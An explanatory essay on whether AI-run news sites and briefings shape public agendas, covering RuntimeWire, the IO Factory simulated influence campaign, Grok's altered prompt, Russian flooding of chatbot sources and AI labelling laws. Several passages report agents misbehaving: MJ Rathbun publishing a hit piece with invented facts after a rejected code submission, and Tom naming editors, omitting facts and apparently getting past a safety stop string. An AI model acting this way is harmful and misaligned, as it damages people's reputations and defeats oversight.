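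Studies of this kind usually infer influence from timing, and Chen's team warns against treating its results as proof of cause. Timing is even weaker evidence for AI publishers because they publish so quickly. Suppose an AI site and a newspaper monitor the same court, and the site publishes ten minutes after each filing while the newspaper takes four hours. In hourly data, the site would appear to lead the newspaper on every case, even if nobody at the newspaper had ever read it.

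### Three hours ahead of WIRED

RuntimeWire's best-known story illustrates this difficulty. At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, OpenAI gave a surprise talk about how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company disclosed that the agents had discussed the attack on a message board. WIRED was among the first outlets to report this, but RuntimeWire had published more than three hours earlier without anyone at the event.

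Merket found the story himself. He told Gizmodo (*An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*) that he was scrolling through X when he saw a photo from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with a QR code for the talk's live captions. He captured the transcript and gave it to his agents, which researched, wrote, edited and fact-checked the article. It appeared about six minutes later. WIRED points out a typo in the subheading and an odd emphasis on agents rebuilding the message board, when the bigger news was that they had created one at all.

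A person chose the topic and the agents sped up publication, so the scoop isn't evidence that an agent's choice of topic influenced anyone. RuntimeWire may not have changed the agenda much, because reporters in the room were already writing the story and the public would have heard about it within hours. OpenAI probably did more than any outlet to put the subject on the agenda by deciding to talk about it. The scoop's clearest effect was that WIRED, Gizmodo and others wrote about RuntimeWire, which made AI newsrooms a news topic.

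A story that nobody else was about to publish would be a better test. Salkever, a former technology editor at *BusinessWeek*, describes RuntimeWire's discovery of Project Parka, an unannounced Anthropic tool for recording and summarising meetings. RuntimeWire found the evidence in the software of Anthropic's desktop app. Without its article, people might not have heard of the tool until Anthropic announced it, if it ever did. But RuntimeWire labels the story as Merket's original reporting and doesn't disclose how much of the work its agents did. The site says that about half its stories begin with something Merket spotted, and that over a recent month he made the final decision to publish on about six in ten.

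Merket told WIRED that his agents had also found a few scoops about startups by searching company websites. The stories were accurate, but he retracted them when the companies asked, as a favour from one founder to another. These seem to be the clearest cases of RuntimeWire's agents finding exclusive news on their own, but Merket's decision to retract the stories limited any effect they might have had.

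### How a small site could reach people

RuntimeWire's direct audience is small. According to Ingram, it had 205,000 article pageviews in its first 11 weeks, an average of 126 per article. The typical article must have far fewer, because a few hits attract tens of thousands of readers and some articles get almost none. Gizmodo reports that traffic later reached more than 118,000 reads in a month. In the Twitter experiment, the 18 outlets large enough for a traffic estimate had a median of about 2.2 million pageviews a month, nearly 19 times as many. The other 15 were presumably smaller, and some may have been no bigger than RuntimeWire. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, told WIRED that it's "not yet clear" to him that AI-written news sites have much of an audience.

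Volume can partly make up for this, because an AI publisher that puts out many articles can get regular mentions even if each article has little chance of one. RuntimeWire's mentions on Techmeme equal about 2% of the articles it published in those 11 weeks, or roughly three mentions a week. At the same rate, a site that published five articles a week would get one mention about every nine weeks. But a mention doesn't show that other outlets then took up the topic, and Techmeme may have been linking to one of many versions of the same story.

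Chatbots can also bring an obscure site's work to readers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran an AI-text detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract, and it classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot. The true figures may be higher, because the detector missed about 31% of the articles in a test on 105 from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news.

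However, the 16% covers every kind of AI-written page, including health advice and Reddit posts, so the share from AI publishers must be lower. Few of the 25 most cited sites were news outlets of any kind. Two-thirds of the sites with any AI-written page in the sample had only one. Chatbots evidently cite many minor sites, so a small AI publisher has a chance of being cited, but most of those sites get very little exposure.

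When a chatbot cites an AI-written page, the citation has limited influence on which issues people think about, because the user has usually chosen the topic by asking the question. The page may still influence which facts and causes the answer mentions, which is closer to second-level agenda-setting or framing. But when a user asks for today's news, the chatbot has to choose the topics too.

Few people ask chatbots for the latest news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026) reports that 10% of people across its markets use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call AI their main source. About 35% of those weekly users ask for the latest news, or 3 or 4% of everyone surveyed. The growth is mostly in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that use for news isn't rising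 in the UK and the US.

In the same survey, only 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots, but the figure was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else. Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern, says in CJR (2026) that people who ask AI about the news "know the answers they are getting are not perfect" but find AI too convenient to stop using it. These findings are about chatbots, which may draw on well-known newspapers. People might trust a site with no human reporters less.

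Around two in five people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives the impression that hardly any do, citing a figure of 4%. That figure is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of respondents in the countries it covers use chatbots for news. People may exaggerate how often they click through, but a cited AI publisher could gain more readers from chatbots than the 4% suggests.

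Social platforms reach far more people. Reuters Institute (2026) finds that social media and video networks are now the most widely used way of getting news, ahead of television and news organisations' own sites and apps. RuntimeWire's agents promote its articles and turn some of them into videos and a daily podcast, so it can produce material for these platforms at little cost. But the platforms' recommender systems determine who sees that material, and in the Twitter experiment a few subjects spread widely while most barely spread at all.

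### Briefings for one reader

An assistant that chooses news for one person could influence that person's attention without having a publication. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025 as a preview for mobile users on its Pro plan. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT prepares a daily set of updates from the user's past chats, feedback and, if the user allows it, calendar and email. The user doesn't have to ask a question first, so the assistant makes the first-level choice of which topics to bring up.

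A newspaper gives all its readers the same agenda, so they can assume that others have seen the front page. They may then discuss a story together even if it matters to few of them individually. Personal briefings set a different agenda for each user, and The Decoder warns that such personalisation could splinter public discourse and reinforce existing beliefs. It adds that chatbots can also explain complex topics and introduce people to more perspectives.

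Different briefings could add up to a large shift in attention if the same model produces them and slightly favors one topic. Suppose a million people each get ten items a day, and a model update raises housing's share from 5% to 6%. Each person gets one more housing item every ten days, which nobody would notice. Together they get 100,000 more a day. King's team found that three extra articles could start a national discussion, but those articles were public and people could share them. No comparable experiment has tested whether 100,000 private items would prompt more discussion or less.

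A shift in the topics of personal briefings would also be harder to detect than one at an AI publisher. An outsider can save every article on RuntimeWire and count the topics. To study personal briefings, researchers would need the company's data or thousands of users willing to share theirs. They would also need to know enough about each user's interests to separate the effect of those interests on topic choice from the model's effect.

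### How strong the case for concern is

No published study appears to have shown an autonomous AI publisher shifting a public agenda. Other reasons for scepticism are that these publishers have small audiences and that much of their output is derivative. WIRED, for instance, describes The Dissent as mostly aggregation. An outlet that repeats other people's stories in their original proportions doesn't change the relative prominence of each topic, however much it publishes. It can shift the balance only if it covers some topics proportionally more or less than its sources do, so that its selection ratios differ from 1.

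The finances look weak too. At about $100 a day, RuntimeWire spent roughly $7,700 on its first 205,000 pageviews. To break even, it would have needed to earn about $38 per thousand pageviews, not counting Merket's 14- to 16-hour days. That is more than most sites can expect from display advertising.

The low cost also supports the case for concern. An operator who cares more about drawing attention to a subject than about profit could run such a site for about $3,000 a month, less than one reporter's pay in many places. Being derivative would also limit that operator less, because agenda-setting research mostly measures how much coverage an issue gets, and repeating a real but neglected story adds to its coverage. Salkever argues, more hopefully, that agents could bring neglected local problems to public attention because they can read court filings, council agendas and building permits that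 no newspaper can afford to check.

On present evidence, the sceptics are right that individual sites have little direct influence. Their case is weaker on whether other outlets will pick up the sites' stories, because small outlets have started national discussions before and the number of AI publishers could grow quickly. Personal briefings could matter more than either, since a single company can reach a large audience without persuading anyone to visit a new site. But that depends on how many people come to rely on them, and so far about 1% call AI their main source of news.

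AI publishers would be unusually easy to study by experiment. King's team needed years of negotiation to control when journalists published, whereas an AI publisher's operator can have software hold back a random half of its finished stories for a week. A small site's effect on national discussion would still be hard to measure. If that effect were a tenth as large as the one in King's study, a similar design would need about 100 times as many experiments, or 3,500. Researchers could more easily detect whether other outlets and chatbots covered the published stories more often than the ones the site held back. If they covered both equally often, the site's three-hour lead would not have affected their coverage.

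## Who can steer an agent's topics, and who can be harmed

Operators have the most direct influence on an AI publisher's topics, because they write its instructions, which readers rarely see. An operator who wanted people to trust public institutions less could instruct the agent to look for failures by public bodies. This would work without publishing anything false, since there are always some failures to find.

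### A hidden aim on a simulated network

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could run a whole influence campaign by themselves on a simulated social network with no human users. Olejnik explains in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that the researchers decided beforehand what the campaign should influence, in which direction and within what limits. After that, the agents chose every action.

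In the main runs, 1,000 campaign agents mixed with 10,000 simulated users. A manager agent, hidden from the users, read progress reports and sent the campaign agents private guidance. When a simulated user saw a post, a language model judged how relevant and persuasive it was. A fixed formula then combined that judgement with other factors, such as the user's trust in the source, to calculate any change in the user's opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared each run with a matching run without campaign agents.

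One campaign promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects at the same time, and these rose by 0.130 and 0.132 points relative to the matching runs. The other campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. These shifts are small, but each is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers also measured what the simulated users posted about, which is closer to agenda-setting. By the end, 42.6% of their posts in the second campaign touched on its target topic, compared with 2.9% on Russia and 1.0% on insects in the first. There are no equivalent figures for the runs without a campaign, so it is unclear how much of this discussion the agents caused. Users brought up Russia about three times as often as insects, yet opinion on both moved equally far, so the amount of discussion was a poor guide to the change in opinion in this simulation.

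Olejnik and colleagues stress that their results don't estimate persuasion in the real world. The formula assumed that persuasive posts change minds, so the experiment couldn't test whether they do. The experiment also had one campaign agent for every ten users, which is a very high ratio. A network with 100 million users would need 10 million agents to match it.

The experiment is better evidence of how little direction the agents needed. People supplied an aim, and the agents planned, ran and revised the campaign. The aim appeared only in the settings and the private guidance, and Olejnik and colleagues argue that nobody can identify such a campaign from isolated messages. Readers of an AI publisher with private instructions would have the same difficulty with individual articles, though they would know that all the articles came from one outlet.

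### Grok's unrequested topic

Developers can change what a model brings up in many conversations at once. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling X users who had asked about something else about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide* quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

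xAI said that the change violated its policies and values. As a remedy, it began publishing Grok's system prompts (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message) on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to IT-Online, the public would be able to review every change and comment on it. The company also promised constant monitoring and new checks to stop employees changing the prompt without a review.

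xAI didn't name the person responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. It had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Grok itself told users that its instructions were to treat the genocide as real and to mention it even in reply to unrelated questions. That fits its behaviour, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a chatbot's account of its own prompt is unreliable.

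According to xAI, the change affected one bot's instructions, not the underlying model, so it would not have affected an outlet that ran on Grok with its own instructions. A change made in training could have affected that outlet too, and publishing prompts wouldn't reveal it. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

People noticed the change within hours because the topic turned up where it made no sense. They would be much less likely to notice the same instruction in a news agent, because a story about murders on South African farms doesn't look out of place on a news site, even if a second one follows a week later.

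### Flooding the sources

Someone with no access to the model or its instructions can still try to change what it reads. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. The project calls this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

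A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. Their own test produced a much lower figure.

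Three tests from 2026 cover Russian propaganda more broadly. The think tank Demos examined answers about claims by a Russian front organisation under EU sanctions (findings summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження*, 2026). GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only topics with little or no mainstream coverage. The largest test, described in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), used 6,000 questions drawn from both propaganda and ordinary reporting on Ukraine.

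| Test | Answers | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 4 | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Demos | 3,000 | 5 | About one in six supported or amplified a claim; 52% refuted it |
| GDI | 128 per model | 2 | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) repeated a claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | 5 | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when asked about them |

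Much of the gap between 5% and 71% comes from the choice of questions and from what each test counted. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. Those figures are still high, but GDI had looked for the topics on which models were most likely to fail. One topic was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it hadn't, and only Russian state-aligned sites had reported that it had. Mistral answered the question eight times, sometimes stating the capture as fact and sometimes finding no evidence for it.

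Alyukov and colleagues attribute the problem to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from narrowly worded prompts, either NewsGuard's or ones that matched very specific Pravda stories. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. However, the test's 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, each put to the chatbots 32 times, so it covered few subjects.

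Grooming and data voids are also less distinct than the paper's title implies. A network that publishes an article every nine seconds will be the only source on many small subjects, so flooding may work by filling voids. The later tests count against the more alarming idea that the volume of propaganda has corrupted chatbots' answers about Ukraine in general. Greene and Shapiro found even less agreement with the Kremlin on ordinary questions about the country, and more than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

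Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. In a set of 34 matched answers, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 without the list and for only one with it. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim in both conditions (10 in one and 13 in the other), and the sample is too small to show whether the list helped.

All these tests began with a question, so the person asking had already chosen the topic. When an agent looks for its own topics, someone can change the pool it chooses from by flooding it with items. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 items an agent finds are about a certain topic, and someone adds another 100. The topic's share of the pool rises from 2% to about 11%, and an agent that follows the proportions of its sources, as the Ohio editors partly did, will cover it more. Removing duplicates would undo most of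 this if the 100 items were copies of one story, but not if they seemed to describe separate events. A fixed list of trusted sources would keep all 100 out, but it would also exclude everything else from sources not on the list.

A news agent can also serve a propagandist's purpose even when it debunks the propaganda. A chatbot that debunks the Volnoye claim helps the person who asked about it, but if an AI publisher runs a careful article debunking it, thousands of people may hear of Volnoye for the first time. A flood of propaganda could therefore influence an outlet's agenda even if every article rejected it, and a test that measures only whether the articles agree with the propaganda would miss that influence.

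### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

An agent can also harm someone when nobody is trying to use it for propaganda. On 10 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts.

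The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement, which describes the project as a social experiment, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, but the operator had also told it to blog often about its work and to document its dealings with people on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment from someone, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the complaints that followed only by telling the agent to "act more professional".

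These instructions made a post about Shambaugh much more likely, though they didn't single him out. A blog about an agent's dealings with people has very few possible topics, and a rejection is one of the more eventful ones. The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but also not to "be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

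Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. Nobody else can check the operator's account, because the only records of the agent's activity are its public actions on GitHub. The case is also weak evidence of how any particular model tends to behave, since the operator had switched between models from several companies.

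The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. Many asked why he hadn't accepted good code. He had spent longer writing up the task for a beginner than doing it himself would have taken, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having. His estimate is informal, and people who shared the agent's post may already have sympathised with it. The comments still suggest that an unknown blog can damage someone's reputation if readers see only the blog's version of events.

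Coverage of the dispute then did more harm when Ars Technica published an article with fake quotations attributed to Shambaugh. The outlet withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had generated them.

### Tom and the Wikipedia editors

A month later, an agent called Tom wrote about the Wikipedia editors who had blocked it. Tom ran on Claude and OpenClaw, and its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial modelling company. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that Jacobs told Tom to contribute to Wikipedia articles it found interesting. Tom wrote about long-term forecasting and AI safety, including an article on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method. Editors blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

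TomWikiAssist's blog post *The Interrogation* (2026) calls the block fair but objects to the editors' questions about who was behind the account, and it names two of the editors by username. Like the report about Jacobs, the post says that he "set a general direction" and that the agent picked the article subjects without him reviewing the edits first.

It is less clear that the agent chose to blog about the editors. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), which concludes that the bot was performing at its owner's behest. That may be too strong, because a suggestion to write about the episode would still have left the agent to decide whom to name and what to say about them. In the terms used for newspapers, Jacobs may have chosen the topic (the first level), while the agent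 probably chose the attributes and the frame.

Jacobs lost some privacy too. While answering questions on Wikipedia, the agent gave his full name, though The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that nobody had asked for it.

### Misleading with accurate articles

Tom's post also shows how a writer can mislead without stating anything false. Tom left out its attempt to file a formal complaint against one of the editors, which included an accusation of harassment. Tom also wrote that an editor had tried to stop it with a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and that the string had no effect. According to The Wikipedian, the string had silenced the agent the first time, and an editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the code before the string was tried again. These omitted facts make the editors' questions about who was running the account look much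 more reasonable.

An outlet can do the same thing across many articles, each of which is complete as well as accurate. Take an invented restaurant that fails one hygiene inspection in ten. A local AI publisher is six times as likely to write about a failed inspection as about a passed one. The mix of stories its readers see follows from a simple rule:

odds of failure in the coverage = odds of failure in reality × (chance of publishing a failure / chance of publishing a pass)

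The real odds of failure are 1 to 9, so the odds in the coverage are 6 to 9, and 40% of the stories are about failures. A reader who treats the coverage as a fair sample will think the restaurant is four times as likely to fail as it is. The last term in the equation is the same odds ratio that measures an agent's selection of topics.

News has always favoured failures, and few people want an article about every passed inspection. The unfairness is clearer if a second restaurant has the same record but the publisher is only twice as likely to report its failures as its passes. Failures will then make up about 18% of the second restaurant's coverage, and the first will look more than twice as bad even though every article is true.

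A false statement is easier to catch than selective coverage because a single document can refute it. If the site reported a failure that never happened, the owner could produce the inspection certificate and demand a correction. When the coverage is selective but accurate, the owner has no particular sentence to correct. The publisher's fact-checking agent won't catch the problem either if it reads one draft at a time, since every draft will pass.

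Proving the pattern requires the complete inspection records and a fair number of stories. If two of the site's five stories about the restaurant are about failures, unbiased selection would produce at least two such stories about 8% of the time. If eight of 20 stories are about failures, the chance of at least that many falls to about 0.04%. A business in the news every month might eventually gather that much evidence, but a private person who appears in one or two articles never will, whatever remedy the law might offer.

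Even a clear pattern wouldn't show who was responsible for it. A competitor might be paying the operator, the site's sources might be full of complaints about one restaurant, or the agent might be continuing a theme from its own archive, as the Claude station on Andon FM did when it stayed with one cause for weeks without being told to. An operator with the kind of log that reveals drift could investigate by giving the agent the same inspection reports with the two restaurants' names swapped. If the same name still got the harsher coverage, the agent would be treating that restaurant differently for some reason other than its record. The restaurant's owner can't run that test without the operator's help.

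## What AI publishers must disclose, and what they should

The owner of that restaurant would want to know who pays the site's operator, what the agent's instructions are and which inspections it chose not to cover. AI labelling laws mostly require a notice that a machine produced the text, and they don't require publishers to disclose any of these details. The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed guidance on when a publisher needs such a notice.

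### Which articles need a label in the EU

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act applies to deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. At an AI publisher, the deployer is the operator. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

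The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain each part of that phrase. A text is published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. It informs the public if it conveys knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, the courts, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. Local matters count too, and the examples include an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. Nearly everything on a news site would qualify. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

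A news summary that a chatbot gives only to the user who asked for it doesn't count as published. The same presumably applies to a personal briefing such as ChatGPT Pulse, even if one model chooses topics for a million people. Personal, non-professional use is also exempt. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* treats use as professional if it brings in money regularly or is part of a business or trade. A hobbyist whose agent blogs about people it has dealt with, as MJ Rathbun did, might therefore have no duty to label anything. An American company that expects European readers is probably covered.

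Much of the confusion about dates comes from mixing up deployers with providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own names.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label on public-interest text and on deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks in AI output, for new systems | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
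| The same marks, for systems on the market before 2 August | Provider | 2 December 2026 |

The requirement for visible labels on news sites applies from August, not December. An article that an agent wrote in July needs a label only if the site published it in August or later.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a site with an annual turnover of €100,000 would risk at most €3,000.

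### When human review removes the label

A text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's interpretation, reviewers must examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking, a quick approval, an automated review or simply having an editorial policy is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and their identity and contact details must be easy for readers to find.

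An outlet where an editor properly reviews every story can therefore publish without labels. Olivier Robichaud verifies every draft at *Journal Métro*, and a European editor who did the same should qualify. At 15 minutes an article, reviewing RuntimeWire's average of 21 articles a day would take one editor more than five hours. An editor who approved all 21 in half an hour would struggle to show that the review was substantive.

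If an editor reviews only the important stories, the exception seems to cover only those, and the rest need labels. Readers would then see labels on routine summaries but not on investigations, and might wrongly conclude that AI had no part in the investigations. An editor can also decide to publish a story without reviewing it. Merket made the final decision on about six in ten of RuntimeWire's recent stories, but that figure doesn't show how many he checked in enough depth.

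Redazione Zero publishes without any human review, so its articles on matters of public interest need labels. Salmeri's public charter is an editorial policy and the site's AI verifiers are automated, so neither counts as human review. Salmeri's name on the site probably meets the second condition, but an outlet must meet both to be exempt from labeling.

A voluntary code of practice offers operators a recognised way to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories agree to use icons or labels that people will notice immediately. Media companies that want to rely on the exception can use their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a named person with editorial responsibility and a description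 of how they review texts, but they don't have to document each review. A regulator couldn't tell from this paperwork alone whether an editor reviews texts carefully or approves everything.

The exception depends on whether a person checked the text, regardless of who chose the subject. Articles that an agent writes without review need labels even if a person picked every topic. A site that lets an agent pick every topic doesn't have to disclose this or label the articles, as long as an editor checks them.

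EU media law comes closer to addressing agenda-setting. The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection of programmes or press publications and over their organisation. The guidelines recommend interpreting editorial responsibility in the AI Act in line with media law, but they also call it a distinct concept and require legal responsibility for the text rather than control over the choice of subject. A court could give the link to media law more weight. For now, Article 50(4) is unlikely to reliably reveal who sets an outlet's agenda.

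### Labelling in China and New York

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have been in force since 1 September 2025. They require AI services to add visible labels to generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels to the files' metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. People who post such content must declare it. Unlike the EU's rules, the measures make no exception for text that an editor has reviewed. A service may supply material without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but it must then keep records for at least six months. These records could help the authorities find out who produced a text, but not why its author picked the subject.

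New York's FAIR News Act would require a label on news that generative AI has substantially created. According to BillTrack50's *NY S08451* (2025), the bill requires a notice at the top of an article or the start of a broadcast, with penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) lists the contents of the original version, which also included sections on disclosure to newsroom workers, oversight of AI systems and workplace protections. The final version has only transparency requirements and enforcement.

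The bill exempts anything eligible for copyright registration, which in the United States requires a human author. The EU's exception differs, so an editor who checks every fact in an AI-written article but changes nothing could avoid the EU's label and still need New York's. The reverse might be true for an editor who rewrites the article without checking anything.

The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1. The bill's sponsor, Senator Patricia Fahy, said that soon after she introduced it in July 2025, an apparently AI-generated site reported that it had already passed. With a label, readers would have known where the story came from, but not that it was false.

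Such large majorities don't guarantee that Governor Kathy Hochul will sign. In November she vetoed another AI bill, passed almost unanimously, that would have required AI systems to warn users that their answers might be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and thought it might violate free-speech protections, partly because it also covered artistic work. The FAIR News Act covers only news, so it avoids the problem with artistic work, but compelling a news organisation to publish a notice raises other free-speech problems. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* calls the bill constitutionally suspect and hardest on the smallest outlets. It is unclear whether Hochul has since acted on the FAIR News Act.

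### What labels do to readers

Labelling news as AI-generated makes people somewhat more suspicious of it. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a person had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Altay and Gilardi attribute it to people assuming that AI had done all the work without supervision. That assumption would be unfair to many newspapers but may be correct for an AI publisher.

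Toff and Simon (2025), in *Or they could just not use it?*, showed AI-generated news articles to 1,483 Americans. Those who saw an AI label trusted the news organisation about half a point less on an 11-point scale, but didn't rate the articles as less accurate or fair. The loss of trust largely disappeared when the article listed its sources. Operators therefore have a self-interested reason to disclose more than the law requires.

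But a label may do little to weaken an article's influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. The arguments shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Telling people that an AI wrote the argument made little difference to how far their opinions moved, and it didn't significantly change how accurate they thought the argument was or whether they would share it. This differs from the result for headlines, perhaps because a full argument gives people something to judge besides its origin. The label also described the author as an expert AI, which may also have helped the argument remain persuasive.

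None of these experiments tested whether a label changes which issues people consider important. It may well have little effect, because someone who reads ten labelled stories about housing is still repeatedly exposed to the issue, even if they distrust the stories.

### What publishers could disclose about their topics

To judge an outlet's agenda, readers and researchers would need information about how it selects stories. Six kinds seem worth considering.

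| Disclosure | What it could explain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version at each stage | Why several sites changed at once | Means little without the instructions |
| Instructions | Topics the operator favours or bans | Outsiders can write material to fit them |
| Sources | Stories the agent could never have found | Outsiders know which sites to flood |
| Sponsors and other payments | Topics that somebody paid for | Depends on the operator's honesty |
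| Rejected stories | What the agent passed over | Long, and may repeat false accusations |
| Dated changes to any of these | When and why the agenda shifted | Useful only if complete |

Publishers should disclose their sponsors before anything else. Readers may be unable to tell from any article that a sponsor paid for more coverage of a subject, since every story can be accurate and none need mention the sponsor. The disclosure should include payments the agent learns about, because the Grok station on Andon FM began promoting a listener who had paid it one dollar. Privacy is a reasonable objection to naming every small donor, but not to naming a company or campaign group that supplies a large share of the money.

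Naming the model takes little effort, but the operator has to name the one used at each stage, because the model that writes an article may not have chosen its subject. The version matters too, since a developer can update a model and keep selling it under the same name.

A list of changes may be the most useful disclosure for the effort it takes, since software can produce most of it. If an operator publishes the date of each model update, new instruction, added feed and new sponsor, outsiders can test whether the site's topics shifted at those dates. The list should also record changes in how much the agent reads of its own archive.

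The case for publishing instructions in full is weaker. As with Grok's prompts, readers can't confirm that the published version is the one in use. An AI publisher's full instructions may also contain security details or private contacts. Publishing the rules that favour, restrict or exclude topics would usually be enough. Redazione Zero already publishes one such rule, its ban on crime stories, in its charter.

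An operator who keeps some of an agent's instructions private can still make later tampering detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full text of the instructions. Changing even one character of the text changes the code. An auditor who later receives the full text can recalculate the code and confirm that the operator had this version when it published the hash. The match wouldn't prove that the agent was using that version.

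Unlike the other items, a list of rejected headlines could publicize an accusation against a named person that the agent rejected because it couldn't verify it. Operators could publish counts by topic instead, which would avoid this and be much easier to read than a list of about 900 items a day.

RuntimeWire's statistics are a start, but they don't break down its 2.3% publication rate by topic. Suppose the site collected 10,000 stories about funding and 10,000 about regulation. It might have published 230 of each, or it might have published 400 about funding and 40 about regulation, making a funding story ten times as likely to appear. The overall rate could be 2.3% in either case, depending on the other topics. A table of how many stories the site collected and published on each topic would show which happened.

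According to the site, about half its stories begin with something Merket spotted. Labelling each of these stories would let researchers analyse the agents' choices separately.

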